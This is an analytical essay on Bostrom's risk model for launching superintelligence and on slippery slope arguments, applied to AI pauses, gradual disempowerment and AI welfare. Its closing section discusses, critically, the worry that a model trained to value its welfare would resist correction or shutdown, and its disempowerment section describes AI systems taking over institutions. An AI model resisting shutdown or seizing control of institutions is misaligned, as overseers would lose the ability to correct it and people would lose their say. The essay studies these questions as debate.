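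Consent plausibly matters too. A heart patient chooses to risk an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Haggstrom would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, note that nobody seems to have asked even the sick and dying whether they want their families to run this risk for a possible cure.

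The formula also has odd implications for earlier generations. Suppose that people in the year 1300 could expect to live another 25 years, and that an alchemist had an elixir with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 97% chance of killing them all (the numbers are invented). Drinking it would have given them 42 years on average, so under the formula they should have drunk it, and almost certainly none of us would have been born. A defender of the person-affecting view can accept this consequence, because in 1300 we were not among the people who would exist whatever was chosen, but anyone alive today would find it hard to wish that people had drunk the elixir.

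Bostrom presents the model as deliberately partial and says that the analysis does not by itself imply support for any policy. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while others act on them. Bostrom states the restriction openly in the paper's subtitle. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. The analogy is poor on an impersonal view, because a patient's death in surgery does not prevent all future people from existing.

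### What the fuller models change

The simple model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer, though people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's model assumes a constant yearly risk of death and an average of 40 remaining years, so one person in 40 dies each year, about three times the actual death rate. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if its developers launched it today. A yearly fall of 5% means that the risk from launching is 95% of what it was the year before.

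| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best wait, starting from 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | 50% |
| 1% | 69% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | about 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | about 7 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | about 4 years | 3% |

The third row shows the trade-off. When the risk is 32%, another year of research would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of the people in the model would die that year and lose their 68% chance of a very long life. That loss is about as large as the gain from the research, so further waiting stops being worthwhile.

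The 97% figure holds only if nobody can make the system any safer. But the reductio works almost as well against the fuller model as against the simple one. If safety improves by 5% a year, in that model it is still optimal to launch with a nearly one in three chance of killing everyone, and the people in Haggstrom's imaginary survey would refuse that too.

The simple model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, yet few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom corrects for this by giving each additional year slightly less value than the one before, using a curve from studies in health economics. This lengthens the recommended waits, but it lowers the threshold in the simple model only from 97% to about 93%.

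The acceptable risk would fall further if the value of extra years declined more steeply. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little to a life, so a young person would be risking decades mainly for a better quality of life. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks very long lives seem unattractive because we associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that anyone should risk their first hundred years for a chance of living past 800.

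Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If safety improves by 5% a year, someone with eight years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below about 70%, but someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below about 23%. Launching earlier for the first person's benefit would therefore mean gambling with the second person's life.

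Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to work with. He tentatively advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that "now or never" is a false choice. They also want superintelligence built eventually, but they think that ordinary medical research, specialised AI tools and brain preservation offer sick people better odds in the meantime. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer delay. Under his formula, if medicine without superintelligence raised L0 from 40 years to 400, the risk at which to launch would fall from 32% to about 3%, again assuming safety improves by 5% a year. Neither side has settled whether such a breakthrough is likely.

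### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone alive will die of something. Both sentences could be true, but "everyone dies" means different things in them. In the book's title, it means that all people die at about the same time and nobody comes after them, whereas in Bostrom's sentence people die one by one over the next century or so while others are born and humanity continues.

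If only the life-years of existing people count, the two outcomes differ only in when they happen. Suppose a drug gave every living person one more healthy year but made all of them sterile. L0 is 40, L1 is 41 and nobody dies early, so taking the drug scores better on the formula, which leaves out that humanity would end in about a century.

A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that the drug would be terrible for existing people, because many of them want children and much of what they work for would lose its point if nobody came after them. This is a good reply, but an AI catastrophe would deprive them of the same things. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but only for living ones, and he thinks it roughly cancels out because old and young people care about each other.

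Adding a concern for humanity's future to the simple model lowers the threshold only slightly unless that concern is very strong. Suppose people value the survival of humanity as much as S extra years of their own lives. The threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L1 + S). If S is 40 years, the threshold is still 94%, and to bring it down to 10%, S would have to be about 12,000 years. So critics cannot attribute the 97% threshold to the person-affecting view alone, because it also depends heavily on the assumption that the 1,400 years keep their full value.

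Whether one counts individual deaths or only human extinction matters far more once people can wait. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the downside of waiting is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first, which Binder sets at 0.1% a year for illustration. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, waiting is better until that risk is down to about 1%. Under Bostrom's formula, which counts individual deaths at 2.5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. Binder points out that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity.

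The impersonal view also has alarming consequences. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Taken literally, this would justify letting 100 million people die for a reduction too small to measure, and Haggstrom warned politicians against taking it literally. Someone who gives weight to both the living and later generations would launch at a risk between Binder's 1% and Bostrom's 19%. Even at 1%, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, roughly as many people as now die from all causes in sixteen months.

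## When a slippery slope argument is strong

The remark that the case against AI would have stopped electricity can also be a slippery slope argument if it warns about where a first ban would lead. Some slippery slope arguments are good, and judges and legislators use them all the time, though logic textbooks often list them as fallacies. Jefferson's survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* separates logical slopes, including those built on a vague boundary, from causal ones. The two kinds need different support, but people who use them often mix up the two.

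### Slopes of logic

On a logical slope, accepting A commits us to B because there is no relevant difference between them. Jefferson's example is John Keown's argument against voluntary euthanasia. Keown argues that a doctor who ends a patient's life on request must have judged that the patient would be better off dead. The same judgement would justify killing a patient who cannot express a wish, so anyone who accepts voluntary euthanasia must also accept non-voluntary euthanasia.

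The argument that anyone who accepts voluntary euthanasia must also accept euthanasia without consent is closely related to a reductio. It doesn't predict what doctors will do, so it would be just as good or bad if no doctor ever killed a patient without consent. It can also be answered in the same ways as a reductio. For example, a supporter of voluntary euthanasia can narrow the principle to require both the doctor's judgement and the patient's request. Some people use the same kind of argument to argue for allowing something. They say that since schools already try to improve children's thinking with better teaching and smaller classes, there is no good reason to forbid treatments that improve it by acting directly on the brain.

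A slippery slope argument can also weaken because people no longer find its consequence shocking. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's *Vindication of the Rights of Woman* with a *Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which extended the case for women's rights to animals. LaFollette (2005) points out in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that this argument worked only on readers who found animal rights ludicrous, and that few people do now, even among those who reject them.

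### The paradox of the heap

Some logical slopes have a great many tiny steps. Their model is an ancient Greek paradox that Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, traces to Eubulides, a philosopher of Plato's time:

- A million grains of sand make a heap.
- Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
- So a single grain of sand is a heap.

The psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) give a version about abortion in *The Slippery Slope Argument*. The argument is that a foetus is sentient at birth, and one second cannot make the difference between being sentient and not, so it was also sentient a second earlier, and so on back to conception.

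The same reasoning also works in reverse. A newly fertilised egg is not sentient, and no single second of development can make it sentient, so a baby is not sentient at birth. The two conclusions contradict each other, so something the arguments share must be wrong, probably the premise that a single second never makes any difference. Hardly any philosophers use similar reasoning about single hairs to deny the difference between a bald man and one with a full head of hair, but they still disagree about exactly what is wrong with the premise. There may be a sharp boundary that nobody can find, or each step may make a difference too small to notice.

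When a boundary is vague, some cases in the middle have no clear answer and any line through them will be partly arbitrary, but the two ends may still differ. Jefferson illustrates this with speed limits. A limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but it does not follow that people may as well drive through a village at 90.

An arbitrary line can still be hard to defend in practice. If a council sets a speed limit of 30, drivers will ask why it isn't 32, and the council may raise it, then raise it again. Whether that happens depends on how councils and drivers behave, and can't be settled by logic.

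### How one step can cause another

A causal slope is a forecast. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B, even if B remains unlikely. Pointing out that A and B are different does little to rebut the forecast, because the outcome depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will act on the difference. A weak logical slope can therefore contribute to a real causal one if enough people find it convincing.

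Volokh's main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. A government that banned guns without a register would have to search every home, which would be expensive and would anger even people who own no guns. With a register, the police would know where to look, and they may also have the legal grounds that the American constitution requires for a search. Registration therefore makes confiscation easier, even if everyone can tell the two policies apart and nobody has changed their mind about guns. Volokh considers these the only fairly plausible routes from registration to confiscation, but describes several others that may matter more in other cases.

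Precedent is one thing that can make a slippery slope argument strong. A court that decides a case by analogy with an earlier one creates a new precedent that the next court can compare its own case with. After several such decisions, the law may be far from anything the first judge intended. Legislatures don't have to follow precedent, but they face similar pressure because people demand equal treatment and tend to assume that an existing law has good reasons behind it.

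Habituation works on people who are too busy to fight small changes. The top rate of American income tax was 2% in the 1890s and 91% in the 1950s, and few voters in the 1890s would have accepted 91%. Volokh presents this only as a possible slippery slope, since the country also changed in other ways.

The categories people use can also shift. Jefferson quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, taken from Nelson Goodman, of Han van Meegeren's Vermeer forgeries. Experts compared each new forgery with the accepted Vermeers, which by then included van Meegeren's earlier forgeries, so they accepted worse and worse paintings. It became obvious how bad the latest ones were only when someone compared them with genuine Vermeers alone.

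A first step may also create an organised interest that lobbies for the next one. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines marijuana companies spending money to elect politicians who would let them advertise. The companies could not have lobbied so effectively before legalisation, when they had no legal business.

Finally, a half-measure can be unstable because some people like it less than either extreme. Corner and colleagues apply this idea of Volokh's to British identity cards. Suppose that voters rank the options as follows (the shares are invented):

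| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No cards | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards |
| 30% | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards | No cards |
| 40% | Voluntary cards | No cards | Compulsory cards |

Compulsory cards would lose to no cards by 70% to 30% if someone proposed them at the start. But voluntary cards beat no cards by 70% to 30%, and once the country has them, compulsory cards beat voluntary ones by 60% to 40%, because the voters in the top row consider a voluntary scheme a waste of money. The largest group ends up with the result it wanted least, even though nobody has changed their mind. The electorate would then vote by 70% to 30% to abolish the cards, so the slide lasts only if something makes it hard to go back, such as the money already spent.

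A first step can also make the later one less likely. Volokh notes that registration might lead gun owners to fight gun control harder, or might work so badly that voters lose interest in it. A gradual approach is also not always more tempting. *The road to bribery and corruption* (Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they faced the option abruptly than when they approached it gradually.

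Historical cases rarely show which of these effects is stronger. England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after registration, and Volokh thinks registration probably made this easier. But he admits that the confiscations might have happened anyway.

### Working out the risk

Suppose a slope has five steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of happening once the previous one has (these numbers are invented). The chance of reaching the bottom is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33, so the end is unlikely even though each step is likely. The result would be about 0.77 if each step had a chance of 0.95, and about 0.03 if each had a chance of 0.5, so modest disagreements about the steps can lead to large disagreements about the end.

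The figure of 0.8 must be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have been taken. A country that has taken three steps may be more likely to take a fourth, in which case someone who judged each step in isolation would underestimate the total probability.

Even a correct figure of 0.33 does not settle whether to take the first step, because the step adds no danger if the end is just as likely without it. The decision depends on how much the step raises the probability of the end by all routes, including any outside the chain that the critic describes. Suppose that the end would do 1,000 units of harm and the first step would bring 10 units of benefit, on a common scale.

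| Chance of the end without the step | Chance with the step | Expected extra cost | Net value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.90 | 0.905 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −20 | +30 |

In the top row, the step is not worth taking even though the end result is unlikely. So pointing out that the end result is unlikely does not refute a slippery slope argument. In the third row, the end result is nearly certain, but the step is still worth taking because it hardly changes the odds. The bottom row is a case of backlash, where the step makes the end result less likely.

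The break-even point is a rise of 0.01, which is 10 divided by 1,000. This is a problem for both sides, because nobody can measure the effect of a law on the distant future to within one percentage point. When the end is very bad and the gain from the first step is small, the verdict can depend on differences too small to detect. A slope argument is stronger when a specific mechanism makes the rise plainly larger than the break-even point, as a gun register might if the police could not find the guns without it.

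### What makes such arguments persuasive

Psychologists have tested whether people can tell strong slippery slope arguments from weak ones. In 2006 Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students at Cardiff University four short arguments each, on topics such as euthanasia and identity cards, and asked how convincing they were. The researchers varied whether the mechanism was probable and whether the outcome was very bad or only moderately bad. The students found an argument more convincing when the mechanism was more probable and when the outcome was worse. Both factors should matter according to the calculation above, though the students relied on the researchers' descriptions of the mechanisms without checking them.

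A second experiment, with another 60 students, tested the idea of shifting categories. The students read about an invented dispute in Finland, where land with an unusually high number of large animal species was protected from building. Sites with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, and sites with 224 and 259 had qualified. Some students then had to classify a site with 179 species. When they were also told that a site with 194 had qualified, 11 of 15 said that the new site should too. When the added site had 218 species instead, none of 15 said so. The new site's count is closer to 194 than to the 149 of a site that failed, but closer to 149 than to 218.

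The other students rated an argument that protecting the added site would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. Their average rating was 4 when the added site had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So the argument was more persuasive when the first decision did change people's classifications. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) describes later experiments in which slope arguments were again stronger when their two ends were more similar. People's confidence that the ends belonged in one category also predicted how strong they found the argument.

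These results show that one link in a causal slope can be real, but they come only from students sorting sites by a number. Moral cases have no such number, and Jefferson points out that people with different values see different similarities between cases. For example, some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would lead to people marrying animals. Most people find this absurd, but it may have seemed likely to someone who considered both equally unnatural.

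Anderson et al. (2025) ran 15 studies on who finds slippery slope arguments persuasive, with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Most participants rated everyday arguments, such as one in which eating a single cookie leads to eating ten the next day and then to gaining 15 pounds. More conservative participants rated the arguments as more logical. The average correlation was 0.24, so political outlook accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. People with extreme views were no more susceptible than moderates. The researchers also had ChatGPT score about 57,000 Reddit comments for slippery slope thinking, and conservative forums scored only slightly higher than liberal ones.

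The researchers attribute the difference partly to intuitive thinking. In a study of 404 people, conservatives relied more on intuition, which statistically explained part of their higher ratings. In another study, of 501 people, the researchers told half to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering. This group averaged 4.00 on a nine-point scale, against 4.49 for the rest. The effect was about one point among conservatives and 0.2 among liberals, but the difference between those effects was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that careful thought mainly affects conservatives.

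One finding suggests that slippery slope arguments can mislead people of any politics by adding plausible detail. Anderson et al. asked 500 participants to rate arguments either with or without a middle step. In the full version of one argument, Dan spends an extra $5 today, will spend an extra $20 tomorrow, and will soon be broke. The short version leaves out the $20. Participants rated the full versions as more logical. The added step makes the slope easier to imagine, but the full version cannot be more probable than the short one, because it requires the extra step as well as everything in the short version.

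These findings don't show which slippery slope arguments are right. Nobody checked how often people like Dan go broke, so a participant who dismissed every argument may have been as mistaken as one who accepted them all. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a conservative's warning about a new law because conservatives rate slippery slope arguments about cookies more highly.

### Should people avoid them?

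LaFollette accepts that some slippery slope arguments are sound but advises people to stop using them. His reasons are that such arguments are usually vague but still frighten people, and that people have often used them to defend injustice. In 1846 a prominent American preacher argued against freeing slaves by warning that black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. His forecast was reasonable, but he was wrong to think this would be a terrible outcome.

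A slide can be a sign that people are learning. *The Slippery Slope*, by Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt, presents a formal model in which voters who underestimate a public programme try a moderate version, find that it works, and then support a bolder one. If people will come to accept B through this kind of learning, their future acceptance is some evidence that B is not so bad. It is much weaker evidence if they will accept B because they have stopped paying attention, and no evidence if B will come about because an opposing group has gained power.

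LaFollette's most general objection is that anyone with good evidence doesn't need a slippery slope argument. Suppose a recovering alcoholic asks a counsellor whether it's all right to have one drink at an office party. If a single drink has repeatedly led this person back to heavy drinking, the counsellor is right to say no, and talk of a slope adds nothing. Without any such evidence, the advice would be overcautious, since many people drink without becoming alcoholics.

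A slippery slope argument is open to objection when it leaves out the steps between the first decision and the feared outcome. In 2015, Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, to prevent a group of often fatal diseases. Critics called it the first step towards designer babies, and *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton calls this exchange a stalemate. The critics had not described the steps in between, and the magazine had refuted only the claim that one approval automatically leads to others, which the critics did not need to make. If they had described the steps and given some evidence for them, LaFollette would have called the result an ordinary causal argument and Volokh would have called it a slippery slope argument, but both would have had to take it seriously.

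They differ more over what to do when the evidence is thin. Volokh argues that a majority that can stop now may still be able to stop later but no longer want to. Since voters have little time to study each proposal, he thinks it can be reasonable for them to oppose even small steps in areas they care about, unless the benefits are large. LaFollette fears that a habit of opposing small steps makes people afraid of all change. Another drawback is that Volokh's rule would reject the step in the example above that raised the risk by only 0.005.

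The Cardiff students gave lower ratings to slippery slope arguments with improbable mechanisms. This is some evidence against some critics' suspicion, itself a slippery slope argument, that people who accept one such argument will keep accepting others until they oppose every reform.

People who want the first step but fear the last can also try to make the last step less likely. Volokh suggests that a firm constitutional right to own guns would let gun owners accept registration with less fear of confiscation, and that a compromise that gives something to each side would keep either from gaining momentum. In the example where the step raised the risk from 0.10 to 0.12, suppose a safeguard costs 3 and limits the rise to 0.003. The step is then worth taking, because it gains 10 and costs 6, made up of 3 for the safeguard and 3 for the added risk.

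## Slippery slopes in the AI debate

Opponents of a pause in AI development warn that it could end in a worldwide police state. People who fear AI warn that handing it one sensible decision after another could leave humanity with no real say in its own affairs. More recently, some have warned that concern for the welfare of AI systems will make them very hard to control. All three arguments are mainly causal slippery slopes.

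### From a pause to a police state

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose argued against a pause in an online debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*. Barnett's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Governments halt the training of the most powerful AI systems for a limited time.
2. When the time is up they extend the halt, because nobody can prove that the next systems would be safe.
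3. Chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so more and more people could train a forbidden system.
4. To keep the halt going, governments monitor smaller and smaller computers and force every country to take part.
5. The world ends up with a global police state.

Barnett expects the halt to be extended by default. If a capable system might hide its intentions, developers may need decades to find a proof of safety that would satisfy a regulator. Lifting the halt would also become more frightening over time, because chip makers would keep improving their chips and companies could jump to far more powerful systems as soon as it ended. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a legal halt that has no fixed end date and delays advanced AI by more than ten years.

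The historical cases don't clearly show that temporary moratoriums become permanent. Barnett mentions Germany, which began a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had only postponed the closures in 2010, so the moratorium may have done little more than restore an older policy. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a treaty against tests above ground in 1963. But the moratorium collapsed before the treaty was signed, and in 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested. The lasting ban came from a new negotiation rather than an extension of the moratorium.

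Other halts were short, as Barnett acknowledges. Biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA within about a year, after agreeing on safety rules. In 2017 the American government lifted its 2014 halt on funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. A temporary pause on AI could well outlast its deadline, but these cases don't show that it usually would.

The claim about cheaper training has better support. The price of computing has halved every two or three years for decades. Barnett calculated that even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their original level within about a decade. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given result, which by one estimate halved every nine months in image recognition. If both trends continued, the cost of training would return to its original level in about two years. But a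 halt would probably slow the improvement in methods, because money and researchers would move elsewhere.

The fourth step is the weakest. When a ban gets harder to enforce, governments can let it lapse instead of enforcing it more harshly. Alexander calls the worry about world dictatorship "silly" for this reason. Global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and he expects people who dislike AI to turn against a ban once it affects their laptops. David Manheim, another participant, pointed out that no treaty of this kind has yet led to global tyranny. Barnett told one doubter that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, but this doesn't show that treaties create such governments.

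Barnett says that a very long pause would *need* a police state, but he allows that this may only mean the pause would fail. His point predicts tyranny only if governments would rather build a police state than give up the ban. Belrose mainly expects a pause to cover only some countries, with illegal laboratories springing up and the least cautious researchers moving abroad, and fears tyranny only if the pause became truly global. Failing to stop illegal laboratories would not in itself create a police state, though it might create pressure for a harsher ban.

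Some critics of Barnett and Belrose reply that regulation has often held back a single field without tyranny or general stagnation. In 1973 American officials projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulators tightened the rules, building plants became very expensive, and nuclear power's share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s. The rest of the economy kept growing, and enforcing the rules did not require a police state. Alexander adds that California has come close to banning new housing, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state.

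This is good evidence that ordinary bureaucracy can stifle an industry, but weaker evidence about AI, because California's housing rules can limit building in California however much Nevada builds. Barnett replied to Alexander that banning AI in the United States is not enough if somebody can train it in Switzerland. The ban on biological weapons is a closer comparison because it was meant to apply across borders. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept developing the weapons. Other countries did not respond by setting up a world government, which supports Alexander's prediction that treaties fail quietly. But a pause on AI that failed in the same way would not protect anyone from superintelligence.

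The evidence on stagnation has a similar limit. Nuclear power mattered to one industry, whereas AI now contributes to research in many fields, so holding AI back would slow more of the economy. But if more powerful systems were halted, people could still use the systems they already have.

Alexander also relies on the kind of argument he dismisses. In the same essay he predicts that without AI there is at least an even chance that humanity will be dead or in steep decline within a century, partly because of "rising totalitarianism". Barnett wrote to him that it makes little sense to take that possibility seriously while dismissing the possibility of a clumsy worldwide ban. Alexander replied that he finds decades of stifling regulation more likely than a global police state. The distinction is reasonable, but he gives little evidence for either forecast. Barnett is open to the same criticism.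 He rejects the main arguments for an AI catastrophe as abstract and remote from evidence about real systems. His own argument that a pause could lead to a police state is just as abstract, though he calls its conclusion uncertain.

Barnett predicted that ideas which seemed absurd in 2023 would become mainstream, and the demands have grown since then. By October 2026, even AI companies were suggesting a coordinated slowdown, as Alexander noted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. But no government had imposed the pause, so the pause cannot have caused the change. A more likely cause is that AI became more capable and more alarming, which would have happened without a slippery slope.

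### Handing over decisions

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever plotted against them. They call this gradual disempowerment. In outline:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at one kind of work after another, including making decisions, and people hand that work over.
2. Companies and governments that hold back lose ground to those that don't, so nearly all of them follow.
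3. The economy and the state stop depending on ordinary people, who lose the influence that came from being needed.
4. Companies that profit from the change use their wealth to shape law and culture in favour of more of it.
5. People permanently lose any real say, and may eventually lose the resources they need to live.

The main mechanism is competition, helped by a growing interest group that lobbies for the next step. Kulveit and co-authors think governments have served citizens fairly well partly because they needed them as workers and taxpayers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to them. The steps also reinforce one another. For example, people might try to protect their jobs through politics, but the companies replacing them would have more and more money to spend on politics.

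Borretti's *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) separates this competitive version from a stronger one, in which people willingly hand over power because they believe, correctly, that AI will use it better. Borretti, a programmer who used to be optimistic about AI, was persuaded by many small observations: a paper against using language models in mathematics that read as if a model had written it, a professor who defended having AI write papers, and people who treat ChatGPT as an oracle. These observations show that people will give up effort and sometimes judgement, but not that they will give up authority, since anyone who asks ChatGPT for advice can still ignore it.

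There is plenty of evidence that people are handing over work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal was (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Being Against Handoverism*). This is one insider's impression, but it fits the claim about competition.

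The loss of influence in step 3 is much less certain. Some critics compare humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost power in the industrial revolution while many of its members stayed comfortable. Retired people don't work either, and they live on savings and pensions that the law protects. The usual answer is that other people run the state that protects pensioners, and that pensioners can vote. If AI systems also ran the police and the courts, the law would protect people only as long as those systems upheld it. People's savings might not help for long, because AI systems would probably invest better and come to own most of the wealth.

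Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They deny that even human-level AI would make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible. If they are right, governments will still need people, and people will keep some influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. Progress has been uninterrupted so far, but assuming it will continue also means assuming that nobody manages to step in while people still can.

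### The quarrel of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about this slope in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Critics told Mills that this would start a "slippery slope to forfeiting free will". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

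Supporters of handing some decisions to AI often start from self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less once statistics show that computers drive more safely. The general principle is that whoever performs better should decide. By that principle, AI should govern if it one day makes better policy than parliaments do. This is a logical slope, and it works as a reductio for anyone who accepts the principle but rejects AI government.

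Amodei answered by narrowing the principle. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. In the post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The distinction is reasonable because a passenger mostly wants to arrive safely, while citizens want to be able to choose and remove their government as well as get good results from it. Outperforming every minister would therefore not give AI a right to govern.

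The distinction answers the logical slippery slope argument but not the causal one, because a country can give up governing one task at a time. Members of a parliament might ask AI to draft the bills, forecast their effects and check whether the laws are working. They would still vote, and no one would have handed over governance, but they might have no independent basis for voting against the system's recommendations.

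Some decisions are also hard to classify. According to Mills, Amodei said earlier in 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy, and in a 2024 essay he described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. Choosing whom to shoot and deciding how to distribute wealth look more like governing than like driving a car. But Amodei has said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if AI would make better decisions.

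Observers disagree about what Amodei believes. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements and considers the original charge uncharitable, since anyone who lets AI write software is already giving it some decisions. The slippery slope argument depends only partly on what Amodei privately wants, because competition could push a company toward a handover against its leaders' wishes.

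Amodei's rivals have a consistency problem too. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused them of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". OpenAI also sells systems that do more and more work on their own. If automating tasks leads to surrender, OpenAI is helping to cause it as well, and if it doesn't, critics need a different argument against Anthropic.

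The belief that nobody can stop the slide may speed it up, because people who hold it have little reason to resist. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a lecture that many people in the industry expect AI to take control of institutions because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it's good. The Harvard Crimson (2026) covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed builder at a large AI company who dislikes the prospect of rule by AI but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. This fatalism is some evidence of how AI companies will behave, but it doesn't show that voters and legislators are powerless.

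### The welfare of AI systems

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. Given that uncertainty, a narrow rule reduces the company's risk of doing wrong while restricting users very little.

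Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he also considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous". His argument has few steps:

1. Developers tell a model during training that its welfare matters.
2. The model learns to give weight to its own interests.
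3. It resists when people try to correct it or switch it off.

The mechanism is the training itself, so this slope could operate without any change in public opinion or the law. The last step is doubtful, because a model might treat its welfare as one consideration among others and still accept being switched off, much as employees can care about their jobs and still leave when they are dismissed. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and a model might learn this along with concern for its own welfare. Suleyman could reply that the two will conflict when it matters most, because a model that valued its own survival would want to prevent being switched off.

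The argument also fits the October rule poorly. The rule governs users' behavior, and Anthropic could enforce it without teaching Claude anything about welfare. Future models might learn of the rule from internet training data, but they will also learn of Suleyman's warnings and a century of stories about robots that rebel. The slippery slope argument is a better objection to telling models directly that their interests count.

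The forecast doesn't depend on Suleyman's view about consciousness, because a model that felt nothing could still learn to protect itself. If models do have interests, a company might have to weigh them against the need for control, as a hospital weighs a patient's freedom against the risk of infection.

Developers could test this slope. They could train two copies of a model identically, except for teaching only one that its welfare matters, and compare how often each resists being switched off in a simulation. The result might surprise both sides, because a model that had learned that people disregard its interests might resist more. Without such a comparison, there is little evidence for either Suleyman's warning or a confident dismissal of it.

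### Where each slope could stop

| Feared outcome | Steps | Best-supported link | Weakest link | Possible stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause becomes a police state | 5 | Training gets cheaper | Governments enforce the ban at any cost | An expiry date and limits on inspection |
| People lose their say to AI | 5 | People hand over more work | People lose influence over the state | Decisions that the law reserves for people |
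| Models become hard to control | 3 | Training shapes behaviour | Concern for welfare leads to resistance | Tests before release |

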